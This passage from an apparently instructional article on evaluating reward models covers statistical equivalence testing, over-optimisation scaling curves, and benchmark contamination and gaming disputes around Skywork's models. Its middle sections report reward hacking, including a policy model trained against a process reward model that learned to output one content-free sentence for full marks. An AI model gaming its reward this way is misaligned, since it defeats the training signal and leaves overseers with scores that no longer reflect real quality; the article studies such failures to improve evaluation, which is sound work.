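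Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model Skywork recommends as its default, had significant losses under six of the ten changes. Its card gives only a total for RM-Bench, so readers couldn't have learned about these losses from it. Longer responses raised this model's confidence on RM-Bench's chat pairs (effect size −0.382) but lowered it on RewardBench's (0.420), so a claim about longer responses should name the dataset.

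#### Whether it predicts training results

Zang and colleagues then took ten of the reward models and used each to train two policy models, one on clean text and one on text with the same kinds of changes. GPT-5 compared the two on 100 prompts. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the less often the policy model trained on changed text won (rank correlation −0.881). The loss of accuracy predicted that win rate poorly (−0.261).

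This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the sample consisted of five low-risk and five high-risk models, with none in between. Correlations in such a sample tend to be too strong, just as height would predict weight unusually well in a group of jockeys and basketball players. The selection also makes the comparison with accuracy unfair, because it guaranteed a wide spread in audit results but not in accuracy loss. Even for ten models picked at random, a correlation of −0.881 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.56 to −0.97.

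The margin is also a problem because Zang and colleagues set it after the test, at the largest nonsignificant effect size of the ten. In a smaller or noisier test, larger effects fall short of significance, so this rule makes the margin more lenient.

### Why "no significant loss" is not robustness

Reward Auditor is designed to find faults, so a model it doesn't flag has not been shown to be robust. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2's confidence fell under all ten changes in the chat test, but none of the drops counted as significant. One of them had an effect size of 0.192, while GRM-llama3-8B-distill was flagged for an effect size of 0.190 under the same change. The correction for multiple tests may explain this, since its significance thresholds depend on a model's other results. But it would be odd to call only one of these models robust to the change.

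A small test can easily miss a real loss of accuracy. Suppose a change in wording or format lowers accuracy by 8 points, turning 14% of verdicts from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. A test with 50 pairs would miss the loss about three times in four, and a test with 20 pairs would miss it even more often. In either case, the developer could then truthfully report "no significant loss".

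A robustness claim needs the reverse of the usual burden of proof, as in non-inferiority trials of drugs. The loss is presumed too large unless the upper end of its confidence interval is below the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the same procedure for any claim that two methods perform about equally well.

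#### The example release with a 5-point margin

Suppose the developer of the example release wants to add a claim that layout changes such as bullet points lower accuracy by less than 5 points. The developer tests 400 pairs (all numbers are invented).

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 312 | 28 |
| **Wrong before** | 16 | 44 |

Accuracy falls from 85% (340 of 400) to 82% (328 of 400). Only the pairs whose verdict changed matter for the loss, which is (28 − 16)/400, or 3.0 points. With n pairs, b verdicts that turned wrong and c that turned right, the standard error is approximately

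√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here that is √43.64/400, or 1.65 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.2 to 6.2 points.

Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give a much wider interval, −2.1 to 8.1. Comparing verdicts pair by pair removes the variation that comes from some pairs being harder than others, but it requires a record of which verdict belongs to which pair, which is easy to lose. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 test items but hadn't linked them across conditions, so its equivalence test had to use the averages of three runs.

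Now suppose the developer tests 1,600 pairs and finds the same proportions, with 112 verdicts turning wrong and 64 turning right.

| Pairs | Loss | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Claim of "less than 5 points" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.0 points | −0.2 to 6.2 | No | Fails |
| 1,600 | 3.0 points | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Passes |

The usual significance test would give the wrong verdict in both cases. It would pass the model on the small test, which finds no significant loss but can't rule out a loss of 6 points, and fail it on the large test, which shows a real loss of less than 5 points.

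A difference in scores can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared accuracy in the two languages with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four language models showed significant differences of at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the analysis passed the test.

### Choosing the margin and the number of pairs

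A margin of 5 points is easy to defend if it is based on something the user cares about. For example, if version 1.0 is 5 points more accurate than the developer's previous model on tidy text, a loss of more than 5 points would remove the reason to upgrade. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, preregistered a margin of 2 points and used it for every later accuracy comparison. It advises a smaller margin for users for whom a wrong action is much worse than a review.

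Sometimes a margin is proposed only after the main results are in. The reviewers of *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, suggested a margin of 7 points at that stage. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and notes that nobody had established that a 7-point difference was negligible. A model card can include the same two disclosures in one line.

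The number of pairs needed depends on the margin, the true loss and how many verdicts the change alters. The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing if 11% of verdicts change, as in the example.

| True loss | 5-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 350 | 960 |
| 1 point | 540 | 2,160 |
| 3 points | 2,140 | No number is enough |

The developer in the example was slightly lucky to pass, because a test of 1,600 pairs passes only about two times in three when the true loss is 3 points. With that true loss, testing more pairs can't justify a claim that the loss is less than 3.

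Many benchmarks are too small to support a claim that changes in wording or format barely reduce accuracy. The chat section of RM-Bench has 129 prompts according to its dataset table (the text gives 183). If such a change flipped 11% of verdicts on 129 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy loss would extend to 5.7 points even if the measured loss were zero.

Making several versions of each pair doesn't solve this. Four paraphrases of each of 400 pairs give 1,600 results, but a reward model that gets one paraphrase of a question wrong will often get the others wrong too. In the worst case, the interval stays at −0.2 to 6.2. RM-Bench likewise has nearly 12,000 comparisons but only 1,327 prompts. The developer should calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts, with all their versions, rather than single comparisons.

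### Averages, worst cases and seeds

Suppose the 1,600 pairs in the example consisted of four groups of 400, each with a different change in layout. The 3-point average could then hide the following invented results:

| Change | Turned wrong | Turned right | Loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 18 | 16 | 0.5 points | −2.4 to 3.4 |
| Bold type | 20 | 16 | 1.0 points | −1.9 to 3.9 |
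| Bullet points | 22 | 16 | 1.5 points | −1.5 to 4.5 |
| Tables | 52 | 16 | 9.0 points | 5.1 to 12.9 |
| All four | 112 | 64 | 3.0 points | 1.4 to 4.6 |

The claim is true on average but badly misleading for anyone whose responses contain tables. The card should report the result for the worst category alongside the average, as well as the results for every other change the developer tried. The full list also helps readers interpret the worst result, because one category would show the largest loss by chance even if all the true losses were equal.

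If the developer now drops tables and claims a loss of less than 5 points for the other three changes, it is choosing its claims after seeing the results. Someone who tests ten changes, each with a true loss of exactly 5 points, has about a 22% chance that at least one passes. *PRISM* divided a 5% error at each end of the interval by its five claims, which gives 98% intervals. The intervals in the table above allow 2.5% at each end. Dividing that by the four changes tested gives 98.75% intervals, with upper ends of 4.1 points for extra spaces, 4.7 for bold type and 5.3 for bullet points, so the claim about bullet points would fail too.

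No widening is necessary if the developer claimed beforehand that the loss would stay below 5 points for each of the four changes. That claim fails if any one test fails, so adding tests doesn't make it more likely to pass by chance. In the example, the claim would fail because of tables.

The intervals also leave out some sources of variation. Software that adds typos picks the letters at random, so a different random seed produces different texts. Paraphrases depend on the language model that wrote them, and generative reward models can give different verdicts on identical input. The developer should repeat the test with several seeds, and ideally with a second paraphrasing model, then publish the result of each run. If the loss is 2 points in one run and 6 in the next, the spread is more informative to users than the average.

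A developer whose claim fails can still report the tightest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study with more than 11,000 paired trials, did this instead of setting a margin. With 400 pairs, the card for the example release could report that layout changes reduced accuracy by 3.0 points, that a loss of up to 6.2 points is compatible with the data, and that the developer had hoped to show a loss of less than 5. A user who can accept a loss of 6.2 points could then decide to use the model.

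## How to test a reward model under optimisation

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's rare mistakes into common ones, which a rewording test won't reveal.

The flawed reward model adds points for reassurance. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a policy model's responses (an invented figure) is a wrong answer with enough reassurance to outscore every sound response. A random pair of responses includes one of these about 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But best-of-N sampling picks one of these wrong answers whenever the N responses include one.

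| N | Chance of picking a padded wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 147 | 77% |

Reinforcement learning can make this worse, since it also trains the policy model to pad its responses. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a surrogate measure, as the suppression of irregular heartbeats was for the heart drugs. To call a reward model robust under optimisation, a developer has to measure the quality of the responses that optimisation produces.

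### The 2022 curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as optimisation increases. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policy models against these smaller models. "True" quality in this experiment means the gold model's score.

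They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the policy model's responses have moved from those of the starting policy. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write the responses it now writes. The unit is the nat. At 4 nats, a typical response has become about 55 times as likely (e⁴). The curves use the square root of the divergence, d:

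Best-of-N: true reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-N curve, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Both must be fitted to data.

Suppose the developer of the example release fits the best-of-N curve and gets α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values). The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of d² = 4 nats. The divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which equals 4 when N is about 147.

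| N | Divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The claim that choosing from more responses gives better ones therefore holds up to an N of about 147, but that limit depends heavily on β. The peak would come at an N of about 43 if β were 0.30, and at about 1,400 if it were 0.20. The card should give the largest N the developer tested, rather than a peak read off a fitted curve. Users lose little by staying well below the peak, since best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the possible gain.

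The best-of-N curve is well supported, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose its form using values of N up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain, and it can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

A developer can't convert a best-of-N result into a reinforcement learning result by matching the divergence. Using the example's α and β in the reinforcement learning formula would move the peak to d = e³, a divergence of about 400 nats, which shows only that each method needs its own fit. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when true quality was plotted against the reward model's score, so a developer should record both the score and the divergence.

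Many developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the quality achieved at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. The statement "trained with a KL penalty" on a model card is therefore not evidence that the reward model withstands optimisation.

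Random error alone doesn't easily explain why quality falls. If the score were true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance, quality would keep rising, but only half as fast as the score. A fall requires noise with more extreme errors, or a systematic fault such as scoring reassuring answers too highly.

### Where later work departs from the curves

In the 2022 experiments, more preference data helped, but the results gave no clear rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K nats, the gain in true reward has a ceiling that grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes log M, more optimisation doesn't raise the ceiling. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 to log M, so the ceiling can keep rising for about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-N means sampling roughly ten times as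 many responses.

To test this, the researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gain from best-of-N closely followed √log M, even when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The researchers imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting responses they had already sampled, without training any policy models. The result is a good reason to put the number of preference pairs on the card, but a startup can't use it to decide when to stop training.

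The shape of the reinforcement learning curve is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted this curve to results from methods that train a policy model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve. Both rise and then fall, and extrapolating either far beyond the data would be risky.

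Training can also appear to go well for a long time and then go wrong quickly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a language model judge. The judge scored each response normally, then added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, such as praising itself. Because they recorded the normal score separately, they could see when the policy model began to exploit the bonus.

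This happened in six of eight settings, at training steps ranging from 68 to 478. A test that stopped at step 100 would have caught only two of the six. The policy found a fault sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. Reassurance may be such a feature, if policy models mostly offer it when they are right. The bonus was artificial, so the step numbers don't carry over to other reward models, but they show that a short test can easily miss a serious fault.

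### Whether accuracy predicts results

Developers could skip these tests if benchmark accuracy reliably predicted the outcome of optimisation. In an early study of whether it does, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference pairs with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, and compared accuracy with how much of the possible gain each policy model achieved.

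| Source | Use | Correlation between accuracy and results |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The studies use different reward models and kinds of correlation, so small differences between rows mean little. But accuracy clearly predicts results better for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning. The 0.61 is probably too high, because flipping labels at random makes a reward model noisier without introducing a consistent error that a policy model can exploit.

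Even a reward model's accuracy on the relevant subject may not predict results after optimisation. When Wen and colleagues looked only at mathematics, accuracy correlated with results at 0.61 for best-of-N but at 0.15 for reinforcement learning. They suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during training. They also found that accuracy predicts results better when a test has more responses per prompt, so adding responses is an easy way to improve any benchmark.

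*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging responses by individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with performance in both uses than other benchmarks' scores do. This fits the general pattern that a test predicts performance better when it resembles the intended use.

#### Lineage

Malik and colleagues' strong best-of-16 result is based on responses from a single policy model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, and best-of-16 sampling amounts to less than 2 nats of optimisation. The result supports using accuracy to choose a reward model for light selection, but it doesn't show whether accuracy is still useful for best-of-1,000 sampling.

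Their reinforcement learning runs started from the same policy model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised that average to about 60, so a gap of almost 19 points between reward models made little difference to the policy's final performance.

Lineage, the chain of models from which a developer built the reward model, mattered far more. Even reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same Llama base model as the Tülu policy, could fail to improve that policy. Results also fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. A card that lists only "based on Llama" is therefore too vague for users to spot a mismatch.

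Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the published weights. This advice is sensible but awkward for anyone releasing weights. A developer who wants the release to be useful for reinforcement learning should publish the training data and settings along with the weights, and name the policy models they worked with.

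These runs also can't show how long a reward model stays safe to train against. The published figures come from the best checkpoint, a copy of the policy model saved during training, so they leave out any later decline.

#### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be poor for training. Suppose it scores four responses 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504, in the right order, while scores elsewhere range from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on these responses is 100%, but the scores provide almost no signal for reinforcement learning, because a policy model learns from how far each score lies above or below the average.

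Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance in a reward model's scores slows training, however accurate the model is. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores sometimes trained a better policy than the gold model did.

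The variance of the scores also depends on the policy model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to everything another is likely to write. Developers can check this with little compute by sampling a few responses per prompt from each policy model, putting the reward models on a common scale, and measuring the variance. Low variance wastes computing time. This is a milder problem than over-optimisation, but users should still know about it.

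*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes a related problem. If a policy model often writes mediocre responses and rarely writes excellent ones, training can first concentrate on the mediocre ones and then stall. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre responses low scores may help the policy move past them. The table's evidence for weak correlations comes from the same paper, whose experiments trained each of four small policy models three times with each of 13 reward models.

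#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In R-Align, the policy model trained with RRM-32B collapsed, seemingly because the reward model gave unsound reasons for its verdicts. Lai and colleagues therefore counted a verdict as correct only if its reason also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score correlated with the policy models' results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with at most 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

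The contrast is striking but rests on very few reward models. If the sample was the seven reward models that the paper describes using for training, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.37 would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. One collapsed run can also dominate the result in such a small sample.

The stricter score also gets one close comparison wrong. Standard training of the 14B reward model lowered its stricter score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the policy model trained with it did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1). Checking reasons seems worthwhile for finding a badly flawed generative reward model, but it can't rank similar ones and doesn't apply to a scalar model like the example release.

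#### Evidence for accuracy

*RoboReward* (2026), however, found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning in simulated robot tasks. It measured accuracy by the average error in the score, which, unlike pairwise accuracy, takes account of how far apart scores are. Simulated tasks may also give a policy fewer ways to earn a high score without doing the task well than open-ended text does. Accuracy can thus be a good surrogate in some settings, but the developer has to show that it is one for the intended use.

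### Two process reward models that failed

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models in three ways. They edited solutions, searched for strings of text that inflate scores, and trained policy models against the scores.

The reward models did well on edits that kept the meaning: rephrasing a solution or making it wordier usually changed the score by less than 0.1. Adding 100 tokens optimised to inflate the score of flawed solutions raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95 on Skywork's 1.5B model, but the same attack failed on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. From these results alone, the Qwen model would have seemed the safer choice for training.

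The researchers then trained a small policy model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest. The only reward was the process reward model's score.

| Reward model | Score during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above 4% |
| Qwen 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The policy trained against the Qwen reward model learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The reward model checks each step for mistakes, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. A single sentence with no mathematics contains no mistakes, so it received full marks.

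The policy trained with Skywork's model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% can't have come mostly from better mathematics, because the policy still got almost every training problem wrong.

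The experiment was a severe test. A 1.5B policy model solves very few AIME problems to begin with, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Many developers would also reward correct final answers, which should remove the advantage of the one-sentence response. The results show that a reward model can pass a rewording test, and even resist a deliberate attack on its scores, and still fail completely as the only reward in training, though they don't show that these reward models fail in every training set-up.

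### A minimum test

A developer who claims robustness under optimisation should test each use named in the claim. The multiples in this table are judgements, because no experiment has established the right ones.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy models | Two, from different families | One of the reward model's lineage, one from outside it |
| Amount of optimisation | Four times the largest N claimed | Twice the number of training steps claimed |
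| Quality measure | Checked answers or human judgement | The same, on prompts not used in training |
| Repeats | Interval from resampling prompts | At least three runs per policy model |
| To report | Quality at each N | Quality, reward model score and divergence at each checkpoint |

Testing with more optimisation than the claim covers shows whether users have any room for error. If quality is still highest at the largest N tested, the developer knows that the limit lies further out. If quality peaked earlier, the developer can warn users in the model card.

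#### An independent measure of quality

The test needs a measure other than the reward model's own score, which rises in both successful and failed runs. For mathematics and code, software can check the answers. For other prompts, a larger reward model from a different family can score every checkpoint cheaply, but it may share the tested model's faults, especially if both learned from the same preference data. People should therefore compare a sample of responses from before and after optimisation without knowing which is which.

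The sample of human comparisons has to be reasonably large. If people prefer the optimised response in 56% of 200 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 63%, which doesn't rule out a decline. With 400 comparisons and the same result, it runs from 51% to 61%.

The measure should also cover the task used in training. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, the policy model scored 3 points lower on a health benchmark when trained with a planted preference for certain words than when trained without it. On Arena-Hard, a general test of chat responses, the difference was 0.1.

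#### Seeds and the worst run

Three training runs can reveal a collapse but can't measure a small difference. If final quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±2.5 points with three runs and ±1.2 points with five.

Suppose the developer of the example release claims in advance that 600 steps of reinforcement learning will not lower the share of correct answers. The table stops at 600 steps for brevity, and all numbers are invented.

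| Step | Average reward model score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| 400 | 1.9 | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| 600 | 2.8 | 72% | 58% | 71% |

The average at step 600 is 67%, still better than at the start, but one of the three runs has collapsed, so the claim fails. The developer can report that all three runs improved up to step 400 and that one then collapsed. To claim "safe up to 400 steps", the developer would need new runs, because it picked that limit after seeing the results.

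#### What a small lab can afford

Best-of-N should come first because it requires no training. The developer samples one large pool of responses per prompt, scores each response once, and calculates the expected result for every smaller N. In a pool of S responses ranked by the reward model from worst (1) to best (S), the response at rank k wins a random draw of N with probability

C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N)

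where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a pool of four and N = 2, the best response wins half the time, the next a third and the next a sixth. Multiplying these chances by the true quality of each response gives the average result without any further sampling.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used over a million responses, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. The claim in the example release covers only best-of-16, so testing it takes far fewer. Generating 256 responses to each of 500 prompts would give the developer 128,000 responses per policy model, enough to estimate results up to best-of-64 with some precision. One modern graphics processor could probably generate them within a day or so, and if the questions have checkable answers, measuring true quality takes almost no compute.

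For reinforcement learning, a small lab can use policy models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* did. The 2022 experiments offer some support for this, since policy models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same divergence. But a small policy model may be unable to exploit some faults. When Wang and colleagues asked their 4B policy model to produce the rewarded features, it produced the special format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. It also exploited that fault more slowly during training. The card should therefore give the size of the policy model and not extend the robustness claim to much larger ones.

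Reading the responses is the check that takes the least effort. Anyone who read ten responses from the policy trained with the Qwen process reward model would have noticed that they were all the same sentence. The developer should read the highest-scoring responses at each checkpoint, even in runs where average quality still looks good.

### What a card can claim from accuracy alone

A lab that can't afford training runs can still publish an honest model card. If it has measured only pairwise accuracy, it can report that accuracy for the tested pairs and note that accuracy has been a good guide to light best-of-N selection for other reward models. That is a reason to try this one, but not proof that it works. Even high accuracy doesn't justify calling the model robust under optimisation or recommending it as a training signal. Low accuracy is still a useful warning not to train with the model.

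For the example release, an invented entry could read:

> Pairwise accuracy is 85% on 1,600 pairs of English responses about school mathematics and general knowledge. We have not measured the quality of responses selected with this reward model or of policy models trained on its scores. Anyone using it for reinforcement learning should track quality with a separate measure and save checkpoints, because the reward model's score can keep rising while quality falls.

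If the lab later runs the best-of-N test, it can replace part of the second sentence with a result:

> For two named policy models, choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of correct answers from 62% to 71%. The share was still rising at 64 responses, the largest number tested.

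## How to keep test data independent of the model

A test score is evidence of how the model will perform on new inputs only if the test data influenced neither the model nor the choice of which result to publish. Otherwise, the score can be misleading even if the developer ran every test described so far correctly.

Test data can lose its independence from the model in three ways. Test items can enter the training data, which is called contamination. The developer can keep whichever data or settings raise the score on a public benchmark, so that the model adapts to the benchmark without training on any of its items. Or the developer can test many versions and report only the best result.

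Tuning to a benchmark is common enough that developers describe it openly. Skywork's card for its 2024 reward models says it kept only the safety pairs whose labels an earlier reward model agreed with, because this improved "Safety" and largely preserved "Chat", "Chat Hard" and "Reasoning". These are RewardBench's four categories, so Skywork apparently chose training data based on its benchmark scores. This isn't dishonest, but a score used to choose training data can't also be an independent test of the resulting model.

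Reporting the best of many versions inflates a score even when nobody tunes anything. Suppose the developer of the example release trains 20 versions, all truly 85% accurate, and tests each on 400 pairs. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 88% on average. The real inflation is smaller because related versions share many mistakes, and a larger test would reduce it further. Small gains can still affect rankings, since the top 12 reward models on RewardBench were within 2.1 points of each other in October 2024.

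The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies could test several private variants there and publish only the result they liked. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

### How Skywork's data came to overlap with RewardBench

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork published that year. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on them took first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, then found that the training data contained some of the benchmark's prompts, and published the evidence as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

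Lambert's script looked for runs of at least seven words that appeared in both datasets. It found matches in 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, including 530 about code or mathematics. Some of these may be harmless matches on stock phrases, but others were plainly the same prompt.

The overlap came from Magpie, a method that prompts a language model with an empty chat template so that it generates the user's question. Llama 3.1 405B generated the questions in the affected part of the data. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, and calls the contamination unintentional. A developer can therefore end up with test items in the training data without copying from the benchmark.

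Skywork removed 4,957 overlapping pairs from its training data, published the list, and retrained its models. The 27B model's RewardBench score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8B model's from 92.5 to 93.1. The overlap therefore seems to have done little to inflate the scores, although one training run per dataset is too few to rule out a small effect. A shared prompt also reveals less about the test than a shared pair, because the training data may contain different responses to that prompt.

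### The JudgeBench dispute

Skywork posted the paper on its second generation of reward models on 2 July 2025. The variant trained on all 40 million pairs scored highest among reward models on all seven benchmarks. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, doubted that one small model could improve so much on tests that correlate weakly with one another. Skywork had not released the new training data, and the paper didn't report using the new reward models to train a policy model. Wang works on reward models at NVIDIA, a competitor, but the weights and JudgeBench are public, so anyone can rerun the test that followed.

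JudgeBench contains 154 pairs of answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. The responses still gave the chosen letter once, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same on the edited pairs.

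| Skywork model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40M variant | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 8B, recommended | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B v0.1 (2024) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B v0.2 (2024) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M variant lost a net 21 correct verdicts, while the others lost 7 to 9, and its lead over the recommended model disappeared. This is good evidence that part of its score depended on a quirk of JudgeBench's format.

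The result is weaker evidence that the variant trained on JudgeBench, because training pairs from another source could have used the same format. The repeated letters may also have made the chosen answer easier to find, in which case a model that had learned to use them would lose more when they were removed. Wang calls the result possible, not definitive, evidence of gaming and admits that the design is imperfect.

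The sample is also small, so the 9-point gap between the two V2 Llama models' drops amounts to only 14 questions. If hardly any verdicts changed from wrong to right, and we treat the two drops as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. If many verdicts changed in both directions, the interval could include zero. Wang published only totals, so readers can't tell which case applies. Small differences in set-up also matter. Skywork reports 76.6 for the recommended model on the original questions, and using that score would raise the model's drop from 4.6 to 6.5 points.

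Wang also suspected the base model, because Llama did much better than Qwen3 after training on the same pairs. But the gaps given for RM-Bench (13.4 points) and JudgeBench (10) are mistakenly those of the 40M variant, which had different training data. With the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

The dispute concerns the variant that Skywork's card calls experimental. The recommended model had the smallest drop of the five.

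### What Skywork added to its paper

A later version of the Skywork paper addresses two of Wang's doubts. It describes a stricter search for overlap, which found no further contamination. It also reports the missing policy training, in which Skywork trained two policy models with several reward models and averaged the results on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model used | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
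|---|---|---|
| None (trained on example responses only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B v0.2 (2024) | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 (2024) | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama 8B, recommended | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The recommended model also agreed with people on 81.2% of an internal set of preference pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good evidence that the second generation is good at more than benchmarks. They are limited, however, because Skywork took the training prompts from its own preference data and the table includes no repeated runs. Neither test includes the 40M variant, so they don't resolve the question raised by Wang's test.

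The 40M variant scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2, which came out only a month before the paper, while the best earlier model in Skywork's comparison scored 82.1. This is the best evidence that the variant's performance is not due to contamination, because overlap with older benchmarks would not easily explain the lead.

### Why secrecy about data can pay

In the broader argument, Wang borrows from economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", which described used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers can't tell, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars left on the market falls.

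In Wang's version, a developer who publishes training data lets everyone search it for test items, while one who publishes only the weights can tune to the test as much as they like with much less risk of discovery. If leaderboards rank both by score alone, they reward the secretive developer, and those who work openly may eventually give up.

Skywork's history is consistent with an incentive to withhold training data. After it published its data in 2024, Lambert found the overlap, and the leaderboard flagged models known to have trained on that data. Skywork withheld its data in 2025, so Wang had to look for indirect signs of overlap. But Wang offers no evidence that open developers are leaving, and companies can have commercial reasons for secrecy unrelated to cheating. Reward models with open weights are also easier to inspect than used cars, as Wang's test shows.

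Wang suggests that leaderboards label every model as open-source (including the training data), open-weight or closed. This would take almost no effort and would avoid a fault in the old flag, which could only catch developers who had disclosed their training data. A model card can include the same label in one line.

### Screening for overlap

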